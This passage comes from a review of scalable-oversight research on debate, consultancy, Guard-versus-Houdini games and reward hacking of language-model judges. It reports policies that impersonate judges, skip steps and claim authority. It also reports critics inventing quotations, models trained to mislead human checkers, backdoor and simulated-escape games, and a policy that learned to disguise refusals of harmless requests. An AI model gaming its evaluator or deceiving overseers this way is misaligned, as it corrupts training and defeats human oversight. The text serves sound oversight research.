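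The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy. Longer conversations may have been about harder questions. The strategy also does not explain why assisted people beat the model on questions about long reading passages too, where they may have contributed a different skill. The reanalysis does show that a team can outperform its model without being able to tell when the model is wrong.

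Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which prior knowledge could help very little. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whose direct answer was correct on three of the four. People scored 55 percent alone and 71 percent after talking to the model, which was significantly below the 75 percent they would have got by copying its direct answers.

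Half of the participants first read model-written arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both.

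The second experiment gave 106 paid freelancers much more time. Each read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, 75 percent of which were answered correctly, and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. One group also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers. That group scored 73 percent and the other 74 percent. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, so a supervisor's growing confidence is poor evidence that supervision is working.

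### Hidden passages and a fairer opponent

Debate helps a judge more when the judge cannot see the evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues let debaters read a passage that the judge could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed. This advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves, so some of it came from debaters showing the judge text from the passage.

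Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced the human judges with weaker language models and added mathematics, coding, logic and questions that combine text with images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant a side at random. Debate also beat a judge answering alone when the judge could not see the text the question was about, but the results were mixed when the judge and debaters saw the same material.

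Random assignment makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and a judge that always agrees with it scores 50 percent. In open consultancy, the consultant picks the answer it prefers, so if it is right 75 percent of the time, the same judge scores 75 percent. Under this fairer comparison, debate no longer consistently improved accuracy. Judges in debates accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

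### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues let the judge see everything and used open consultancy as their baseline. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem and argued for it. In the debate condition, the same model also acted as a critic, which read the solution, chose whether to agree or disagree with it, and argued for that position. The weaker judge then said whether the solution was correct.

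The experiment used problems from two sources with reliable answer keys. It used 976 problems from CodeContests+, a set of competitive programming problems with improved tests. It also used the 120 evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. A puzzle solution counts as correct only if every cell matches.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which, like the Matthews correlation coefficient, is low for a judge that accepts everything. F1 combines the share of a judge's "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct solutions it accepts. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "incorrect" verdicts. If 74 percent of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything gets an F1 of 0.85 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.43.

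The capability gap in this experiment is the difference between the share of problems that each model solves by itself.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate, in macro-F1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
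| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

Debate produced large gains over consultancy for three pairs. The differences for the other two were small and could easily be chance. The gap in solving does not predict which pairs benefit. It is almost the same for the larger Qwen pair (8.5 points) and the gpt-oss pair (8.7), but only the Qwen pair benefited. When the researchers gave that pair's judge a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. They treat the smaller figure as the reliable one and did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt.

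On the three pairs where debate helped, the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, with the false positive rate falling by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and rejected about as many correct solutions as before. When training on the verdicts, reducing false positives is more useful than reducing false negatives, because accepting a bad answer teaches the policy to produce more like it, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward. A proposer's explanation alone made judges more likely to agree in general. A critic could give the judge an input on which the program fails, or point to an example grid that the proposed rule gets wrong, and the judge could check either directly.

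On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant arguing for the same side did not close the gap with debate, so debate's advantage there was not due only to the extra computation. The researchers did not run this control on the puzzles.

A pair benefited only if the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was after reading the solution alone. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse at this than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better. Both strong models were much better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this did not help judges that could check about as well.

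The judge also had to test the critic's claims. The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. Judges in the three successful pairs did so in 91 to 100 percent of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 percent of consultancies but only 31 percent of debates, and the Qwen3-4B judge in 67 percent of consultancies and 53 percent of debates. In debates, these two judges tended to summarise the disagreement instead of settling it.

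These conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held for three pairs and neither held for the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether a careful judge would benefit from a mediocre critic, or a careless judge from an excellent one.

The three judges that benefited from debate also ended up within three points of their critics' macro-F1, so they gained roughly the critics' ability to spot errors and little more. The critics mostly erred by missing errors and rarely invented them. No training had rewarded the critics for misleading the judges, so these experiments don't show how the judges would cope with a critic that had learned to do so.

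Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. On the successful pairs, judges that saw only the opening statements agreed with judges that saw the rebuttals in 94 to 99 percent of cases. In the debate theorems, by contrast, each additional round lets the judge settle harder questions. The difference is probably because a failing input or a mismatched grid is already small enough to check, so a second round has nothing left to narrow down. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a single independent critique is enough for labelling answers, but leave open whether rebuttals would help during training.

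### How accuracy changes with the capability gap

Comparing a few pairs of models cannot show what happens as the gap between judge and policy widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, approached this with the rating system that chess players use. They set up games between a Guard, which tries to catch the other side, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Each model received one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, based on how often it won in each role. A Guard rated *E*<sub>G</sub> beats a Houdini rated *E*<sub>H</sub> with probability

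$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50 percent, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

They then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. They propose that a system cannot play the game at all below some level of general ability, that its rating in the game then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and that above a second level being smarter no longer helps.

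The slopes of these lines determine how much a capability gap lowers the Guard's chance of winning. Suppose a Houdini's rating rises by *m* points for every point of general ability. Making the Houdini Δ points more capable, while the Guard stays the same, then divides the Guard's odds of winning by 10<sup>*m*Δ/400</sup>. If the game is even when the two are equally capable, a gap of 400 points cuts the Guard's chance from 50 percent to 9 percent with *m* = 1, and to 24 percent with *m* = 0.5. With *m* = 0, it stays at 50 percent.

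The results for debate were similar to the last case. Two debaters argued opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and the judge, acting as the Guard, tried to pick the right one. On questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no better at convincing them of the wrong answer. This makes sense, because when both debaters are more capable, so is the one defending the truth. Two other sets of questions gave similar results. On a fourth, BoolQ, neither the debaters' nor the judge's general ability made much difference. Each set contained only 20 questions.

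In another game, the Houdini hid a backdoor, a piece of code that misbehaves on one chosen input, in a working program. Houdinis improved steeply with general ability, while Guards hardly improved. Stronger Houdinis did better because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

Engels and colleagues also calculated how often a chain of supervisors would succeed if each model checked one slightly stronger than itself. Every check has to succeed, so a chain of two checks that each succeed 70 percent of the time succeeds 49 percent of the time. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated success rates of 51.7 percent for debate, 10.0 percent for backdoors, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia and 9.4 percent for a simulated escape by an AI.

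Debate looks far better in that list than it should. A judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, so 51.7 percent is barely better than guessing, whereas random play almost never wins the other three games. A judge's accuracy may also be low even if it does not fall as the debaters improve. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a span of 274 points, so the figures for a gap of 400 extrapolate the fitted lines beyond anything the researchers tested.

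### Shared mistakes and newer models

A single number for the capability gap does not show whether the judge and the policy make the same mistakes. Suppose a policy gets 10 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong, and a judge that relies on its own answers gets 20 percent wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the judge will agree with a wrong answer on 2 percent of the questions. If the judge is wrong wherever the policy is, it will agree with a wrong answer on 10 percent. The judge scores 80 percent in both cases, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference.

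*Great Models Think Alike* (Goel et al., 2025) found that language-model judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as models become more capable. If that trend continues, a stronger judge may catch fewer of the policy's mistakes than the judge's own score would suggest.

Each of Elasky and colleagues' five pairs used two models from the same developer, where one would expect the most overlap. A judge can also adopt a mistake from the proposer that it would not have made alone. On the puzzles, the judges erred mostly because they adopted the proposer's view of the problem.

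The mistakes that judges must catch can also change, because developers replace policies more often than the systems around them. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges trained on one generation of models evaluate the next. They sorted nine models into a weaker group, which solved 17 to 26 percent of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a stronger, mostly newer group, which solved 42 to 50 percent. They then trained judges to pick the correct solution from a pair written by the same model.

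Judges trained on the weaker group's solutions did worse on the stronger group's solutions in all nine combinations of judge and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The drop was partly due to unfamiliarity, not just difficulty, since training on the stronger group's solutions improved performance on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Judges trained on the stronger solutions remained nearly as good on the weaker ones. Almost all of the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training, in one case by 10.2 points.

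These losses are modest, and retraining the judge is a straightforward remedy when a program can mark the new solutions. For a policy that writes migration plans, somebody would first have to mark the new policy's plans correctly. The old judge has trouble with exactly those plans, and the engineers may too.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Correct verdicts on average are not enough if the judge's job is to choose among answers to the same question. A common way to use a judge is best-of-*n* selection, in which a policy writes several answers and the judge's favourite goes to the user. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much of the possible benefit a judge delivers:

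$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice} - \text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best choice} - \text{quality of a random choice}}$$

A judge that does no better than chance has a recovery of 0 percent, and one that always finds the best answer has a recovery of 100 percent.

The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four reasonable answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, a level many developers would consider acceptable. Its recovery was 21.0 percent, and it picked the best answer 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

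The two figures differ because most of the variation in quality was between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from everyone and others get poor ones, so a judge can get a respectable correlation by recognising which prompts are which. A judge that rated every answer about password resets highly and every migration plan poorly might correlate well with the reference scores, but it could not help a hospital choose between migration plans. Among answers to the same prompt, GPT-5's correlation with the reference scores was only 0.27. It also gave identical scores to two thirds of the pairs of answers.

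Cheaper judges can do much worse at selection, even with almost the same overall correlation. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, had an overall correlation of 0.49 with the scores of the much larger GPT-5.2, slightly above GPT-5's correlation in the main test. But its recovery was 2 percent, about a tenth of GPT-5's. Recovery here measures how well the small model reproduced the large model's choices, and no human ratings were involved.

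Easy comparisons inflate a judge's scores. When Landesberg added one deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 percent, although it was no better at choosing among the reasonable answers. A developer who tests a judge on a mix of good and terrible outputs will therefore overestimate how well it separates the similar, competent outputs that a strong policy produces.

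Asking a judge which of two answers is better, instead of having it score each separately, sometimes recovers differences that tied scores hide. On 7,000 pairs of answers, this raised GPT-5's recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. But when Landesberg had judges compare every pair among four answers instead of scoring each separately, recovery fell from 26.2 to 12.3 percent for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8 to 68.6 percent for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Whether comparisons help depends on the judge and the set of answers, so a developer has to measure it for each task.

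Landesberg did not train any policy, but group relative policy optimisation also depends on comparing answers to the same prompt, so a judge that mainly recognises easy prompts would give it very little signal.

### Adapted outputs and missing answer keys

Selecting among many answers is already harder for a judge than a fixed test. If a policy cannot do a task, so all its answers are wrong, and a judge accepts 2 percent of wrong answers at random, the judge has an 8 percent chance of accepting at least one of four answers and an 87 percent chance of accepting at least one of a hundred. The same judge would look excellent on a test with one answer per question.

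None of the experiments in this section trains a model against the judge, which would put the judge under even more pressure. The people in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment often succeeded by noticing that GPT-3.5 had contradicted itself, which would not work on a policy whose wrong answers are consistent. Engels and colleagues prompted their Houdinis to deceive, and training a model to deceive might make it much better at it. Elasky and colleagues note that better labels do not guarantee that a policy trained on them will improve. Their result shows that a critic can help a judge evaluate solutions from a proposer that has had no chance to learn what gets past the judge.

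The tests also need someone to know the right answer. In sandwiching, experts supply it, which works only while some experts are better than the model. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to check, before relying on debate, whether their critic classifies answers better than their judge does. That check requires an answer key too, so it is hardest to do on the open-ended work for which developers most want judges. Answer keys can be wrong. While running debates on BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, the researchers found that some of its tests did not match the problems' specifications.

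The hospital's engineers could run plans on copies of old databases and record which ones lose prescriptions. This would give them an answer key for the factual part of the judge's work, but only for failures that appear in a trial run. They could check the evaluative part only by counting how often the judge agrees with a panel of nurses.

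## Experiments in which a weaker judge supplies the training reward

A policy trained against a judge gets thousands of chances to produce outputs that the judge accepts. If the judge is frozen, its verdicts usually become less reliable as training goes on, and researchers disagree about why.

One possible explanation, the gap explanation, is that the judge works well while the two models are about equally capable, then fails once the policy can write solutions whose flaws the judge cannot detect. According to the judge explanation, the judge had blind spots from the start, and training steers the policy toward them whichever model is more capable. For example, a judge that approves every migration plan containing the words "verified backup" will approve such a plan from a weak model as readily as from a strong one.

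The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the capability gap causes the problem, developers can avoid it by choosing a judge at least as capable as the policy. If the judge's blind spots cause it, a policy may fool even a much more capable judge, so developers have to find the blind spots or add something to training that exposes them.

Both explanations predict that a worse judge will fail sooner against the same policy, because a worse judge both widens the gap and has more blind spots. Most experiments change only the judge, so their results fit either explanation. To separate the two, researchers also have to change the policy while keeping the judge fixed.

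### Early results with reward models and people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, and then trained policies against the imitations. The score from the imitation kept rising. The score from the large model, which stood for the truth, rose and then fell. In the reinforcement learning runs, this true score followed the curve

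$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where *d* measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point, *α* sets how fast the policy improves at first, and *β* sets how fast the improvement wears off. The curve peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>*α*/*β* − 1</sup>. If *α* is 1, lowering *β* from a half to a third moves the peak from about 2.7 to about 7.4, so a modestly better reward model can withstand much more training. Larger reward models had a smaller *β* and roughly the same *α*.

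Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a better score and gained less from training, but the reward model overestimated both by almost the same amount, and their true scores peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. This is evidence against the gap explanation, but it comes from only two policy sizes. The researchers warned that neither policy was capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model, and that their trends might not hold for policies that were. More recent work has also focused on the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits one form of curve to newer reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

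Human evaluators can fail in a similar way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with seven billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using automatic rewards that imitated human approval. People then checked the answers, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Training raised the rate at which people approved answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were right. People also accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 points on the passage questions with one of the rewards and by 18 points on the programs. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people tend to try. Because they had hardly improved at the tasks, they had not become better problem solvers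 than their evaluators.

### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained the most capable policy in any of these experiments, a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 66 percent of the problems. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers used reference answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run where they used them to determine the reward.

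In the baseline, a player called Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In the debate condition, a second player called Bob criticises the solution before the judge decides. The same policy plays both parts, with different prompts. If Alice earns a reward of *r*, Bob earns 1 − *r*, so Bob is rewarded whenever the judge rejects Alice's answer, even if it was correct. A developer would deploy only Alice's first answer, and Bob's criticism is meant to make her reward more accurate.

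| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Researchers often report such results as the performance gap recovered, meaning the share of the gap between a baseline and training on ground truth that a method closes. With the judge alone as the baseline, debate closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or about 45 percent.

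Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 percent probability that debate's peak is higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent. The 45 percent figure is also rough, because the 77.3 percent ceiling comes from a single run. The behaviour after the peak is more useful to a developer, who can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so when to stop training, without an answer key. Accuracy fell when training continued with the judge alone but stayed near its peak with a critic.

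### How the judge's verdicts decayed

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy rose and then fell. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well its verdicts match the truth, dropped steadily. Alice learned to claim authority, skip steps, say that problems were flawed, and insert comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. About 90 percent of her solutions contained such impersonation by 30 percent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

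By then Alice was better than the judge at mathematics, as the gap explanation requires. But posing as the judge takes no mathematical skill, so a policy weaker than the judge could have done it. The judge got worse as the gap widened, but the experiment doesn't show that the gap was the cause.

The results of a run with a fifth of the training data fit the judge explanation somewhat better. The policy trained on reference answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems, while the policy trained on the judge's verdicts lost much less of its reward on new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mathematical skill is specific to each kind of question, while a judge's exploitable errors may be the same across all of them. If so, a policy that learns to fool a judge on a few problems could also fool it on many others.

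In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find and exploit its flaws unless something in training prevents it. This is the most general form of the judge explanation. In the summary of their paper, they lean towards the gap explanation and say that hacking worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy.

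### A weaker judge and an extra turn

To test the effect of a weaker judge, the researchers stopped Flash Lite from reasoning before its verdict and limited its written evaluation to fewer than fifty words. Alice hacked this judge faster than the normal one. Adding Bob's critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting Alice reply to the critique slowed it further. With Alice's reply, the weakened judge trained policies almost as accurate as those the normal judge trained with a single critique.

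The normal judge gained nothing from the extra turn because its verdicts were already holding up. With the extra turn, the weakened judge's accuracy decayed at about the same rate as the normal judge's did with one critique, but from a lower starting point. Kenton and colleagues infer that the rate of decay may matter more than the judge's initial accuracy, although a less accurate judge slows learning.

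This experiment cannot distinguish between the explanations either. Every run started from the same policy, so weakening the judge both widened the gap between judge and policy and enlarged the judge's blind spots.

The researchers also tried telling Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak, with or without a critic. Apparently, she could win more easily by solving the problems than by disguising mistakes. The researchers call this a mild test because an instruction in a prompt is easier to unlearn than a habit from earlier training.

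### Why the critic needed a word limit

Bob can hack the judge too. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, his critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit, kept the game balanced. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters.

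A critic limited to 100 words may not be able to explain a subtle error. The limit also did not make Bob honest. He sometimes pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped, and sometimes quibbled about ambiguous wording in the problem. He learned the same adversarial habits whether his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions or to attack. Against the weakened judge he mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the question.

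Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar set-up, and their critic misled the judge more thoroughly. They used an easier set of competition problems, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy and an eight-billion-parameter model as the judge. The accuracy of the solutions rose during training, but the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. When the same Qwen model served as judge, and so was as capable as the policy, its verdicts were almost perfect at the start, but the critic misled it too, though more slowly. To explain why their own results differ, Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen policy could already solve most of its problems before training, so it had less mathematics left to learn.

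When Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and rewarded Bob for correctly classifying her answers as right or wrong, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for persuading the judge to reach the right verdict, he improved only slowly. His main difficulty was persuading the judge, not recognizing wrong answers. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its first opinion.

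Other changes to training did not help. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. Using critics that did not train alongside Alice worked no better than using no critic.

### Doubts about value judgments

Kenton and colleagues do not assume that their result will carry over to value judgments. They write that when a question has no objective answer, the judge may be much worse at telling a sound argument from a plausible or flattering one.

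Suppose Bob calls the gradual migration reckless because tired nurses will have to enter every prescription twice. A word limit would stop him from winning by length, but a short accusation of recklessness can be very persuasive.

The experiment also scored only final answers, so Alice could earn full marks for a right answer with bad reasoning. When people check a value judgment, the reasoning is often mostly what they want to check. Because the judge and policy share an architecture and similar training data, the result may be only weak evidence about how well a person could supervise a much more capable AI.

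For tasks with no answer key, the researchers suggest training the policy with a small judge and using the judgments of a more powerful model, kept out of training, as ground truth. This works only if the policy cannot also fool the more powerful model.

### The same policy with different judges, and the reverse

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, varied both the policy and the judge. The two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33 and 61 percent of a held-out set of school-level word problems. Wang trained them against eight judges with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, in twelve combinations. The judge read a problem and a solution, without the reference answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The relative strength of its "Yes" and "No" determined the reward.

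Wang measured each judge's accuracy before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The depth of the hacking is the fooled fraction,

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_0}{1-\mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

where FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and FPR₀ is that share before training. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16 percent of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 47 percent late in training. It had therefore lost 31 of the 84 points it could lose, and *h* was about 0.37.

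Most of these judges were larger than their policies, so Wang's gap measures the judge's lead over the policy, as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. If the gap drives hacking, a policy should take at least as long to start hacking a judge with a larger gap. Before running most of the experiments, Wang chose two comparisons in which the judge with the larger gap was the less accurate one.

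| Comparison | Policy | Qwen2.5 judge | Judge's lead | Judge's AUC | Steps until *h* reached 0.5 | Final fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| A | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| B | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the bigger lead was fooled sooner and more often. Across all twelve combinations, the final fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14), so more accurate judges tended to be fooled less. Its correlation with the gap was −0.30, with an interval of −0.80 to 0.34, which includes zero.

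This does not establish that accuracy matters and the gap does not, because the interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. The measures overlap by construction, since for a given policy the gap is the judge's log-odds minus a constant and therefore ranks the judges exactly as AUC does. Their rankings can differ only when judges are compared across the two policies.

That contrast gives little support to the gap explanation. Under the three-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy ended with a fooled fraction of 0.65 and the smaller one with 0.82, the opposite of what we would expect if stronger policies hacked more. Under the three other judges that trained both policies, the final fractions differed by at most 0.04. The speed of hacking was less consistent. The larger policy reached *h* = 0.5 about twice as fast under the seven-billion-parameter judge,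 but the difference almost disappeared at a threshold of 0.3.

Wang also found reward hacking in policies that had barely learned any mathematics. Averaged over repeated runs, no combination of policy and judge improved accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points, while the judges accepted more and more answers. Training with the most accurate judge barely changed accuracy, and training with the weakest ones cut the smaller policy's accuracy from 33 percent to 9 and 2 percent. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when trained the same way on reference answers, so the judge's reward was what limited its improvement. The smaller policy did not detectably improve on reference answers either. Many of the answers that fooled the judges were ordinary, fluent solutions with one mistake. In one, every step was correct except the final sum, which gave 31 instead of 41.

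A policy therefore does not have to be more capable than its judge to hack it. Only one of Wang's combinations bears on whether hacking gets worse when the policy is more capable. In it, a judge with 0.6 billion parameters scored a policy with 1.5 billion, and lasted slightly longer before being hacked than a 1.5-billion-parameter judge had with the same policy. Both judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the smaller one could not have done much worse. The smaller judge also came from a newer model family and solved 58.5 percent of the problems, compared with the policy's 61 percent, so the policy was barely more capable.

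The study also covers only one kind of problem and very small models. Its judges answered without reasoning first, and each combination had just two to four runs. Wang discloses that an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under his direction, and that he checked the figures and numbers. The study tested two policy sizes, which is too few to reveal a threshold. Wang cites Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who found that more capable agents can exploit a flawed reward more, sometimes with a sudden jump in behaviour. Their result is the best evidence in this literature for the gap explanation, but it did not come from language-model judges.

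### Larger judges and judges that reason

Wang describes the other study that varied both models. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2025) trained creative-writing policies with language models as reward models, using policies and reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The size of the reward model mattered most, even when it was much larger than the policy. If the gap explanation were right, the benefit of a bigger judge should fade once the judge was well ahead of the policy. The machine learning conference ICLR rejected the submission, so it adds only a little support to Wang's result.

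Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges do better when they reason before they score. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores on general instructions. They then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using those judges' scores as the reward.

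Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking it, whatever the judge's size. The policies earned nearly the maximum score from their own judge while their score from the gold standard fell. Larger judges delayed this fall and let the gold-standard score peak higher, but policies much smaller than the 14-billion-parameter judge still hacked it. Giving that judge rubrics from the gold standard raised its agreement score from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the policies hacked it anyway.

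Policies trained against a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored increasingly well with the gold standard, with a sharp rise after 700 to 1,000 steps, so reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that one policy, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to refuse harmless requests and surround the refusals with text that made them look correct. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The gold standard failed to detect the trick even after they rewrote its instructions to target it.

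The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a more capable OpenAI model that was not used to train the judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the Llama policy won 89.6 percent of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 won 85.2 percent. The other two policies did much worse, so the effect depends on which model is trained.

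This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the gap explanation, because an eight-billion-parameter Llama model is not ahead of GPT-4.1 by any ordinary measure. It also weakens the case for using a more powerful judge as a stand-in for the truth, since that judge gave its highest scores to refusals in this experiment. Anyone who looked only at the curves would have concluded that reasoning had stopped the hacking.

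The result also complicates Wang's. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard slightly more often than the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge, 87.8 against 85.9, yet the policies trained on the two judges behaved very differently. Reasoning judges that had not been trained on the gold standard's reasoning also scored 85 to 86, and policies hacked them in the usual way. Perhaps the judges trained on that reasoning also learned the gold standard's blind spots, so a policy that fooled them also fooled the gold standard. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that more accurate model-based checkers of mathematics can still be hacked.

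A judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs is therefore an imperfect guide to how well it will hold up in training. In Wang's experiment, a judge's AUC before training probably predicted the damage because it reflects how many wrong answers the judge already accepts. If the judge does explain the damage, the relevant errors must be those it makes on outputs the model can learn to produce during training.

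### What would separate the two explanations

The most direct test would extend Wang's grid so that the policies range from well below each judge to well above it, with several judges from one model family. The problems would need to be hard enough for the policies to learn something, as Kenton and colleagues' were, and each policy would need a control run on reference answers. If the capability gap causes the failure, the damage should start or worsen sharply around the point where a policy overtakes its judge, and this onset should shift when the judge changes. If the judge's blind spots cause it, every policy should end up fooling a given judge about equally. The gap may affect how quickly the failure appears but not how severe it becomes, because a stronger policy could find a blind spot sooner without the blind spot being any larger.

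Researchers would also have to say what the policy is better at. Alice's impersonation and the Llama policy's refusals took no skill at the task, so a gap in solving problems is probably the wrong thing to measure. The gap could instead be in persuasion, but that explanation would be circular if the only evidence that a policy is the better persuader is that it fooled the judge. Researchers would need to measure persuasion independently before training starts, for example by testing how often the policy gets wrong answers past a set of other judges. They could follow Engels and colleagues, who rate deceiving and detecting separately.

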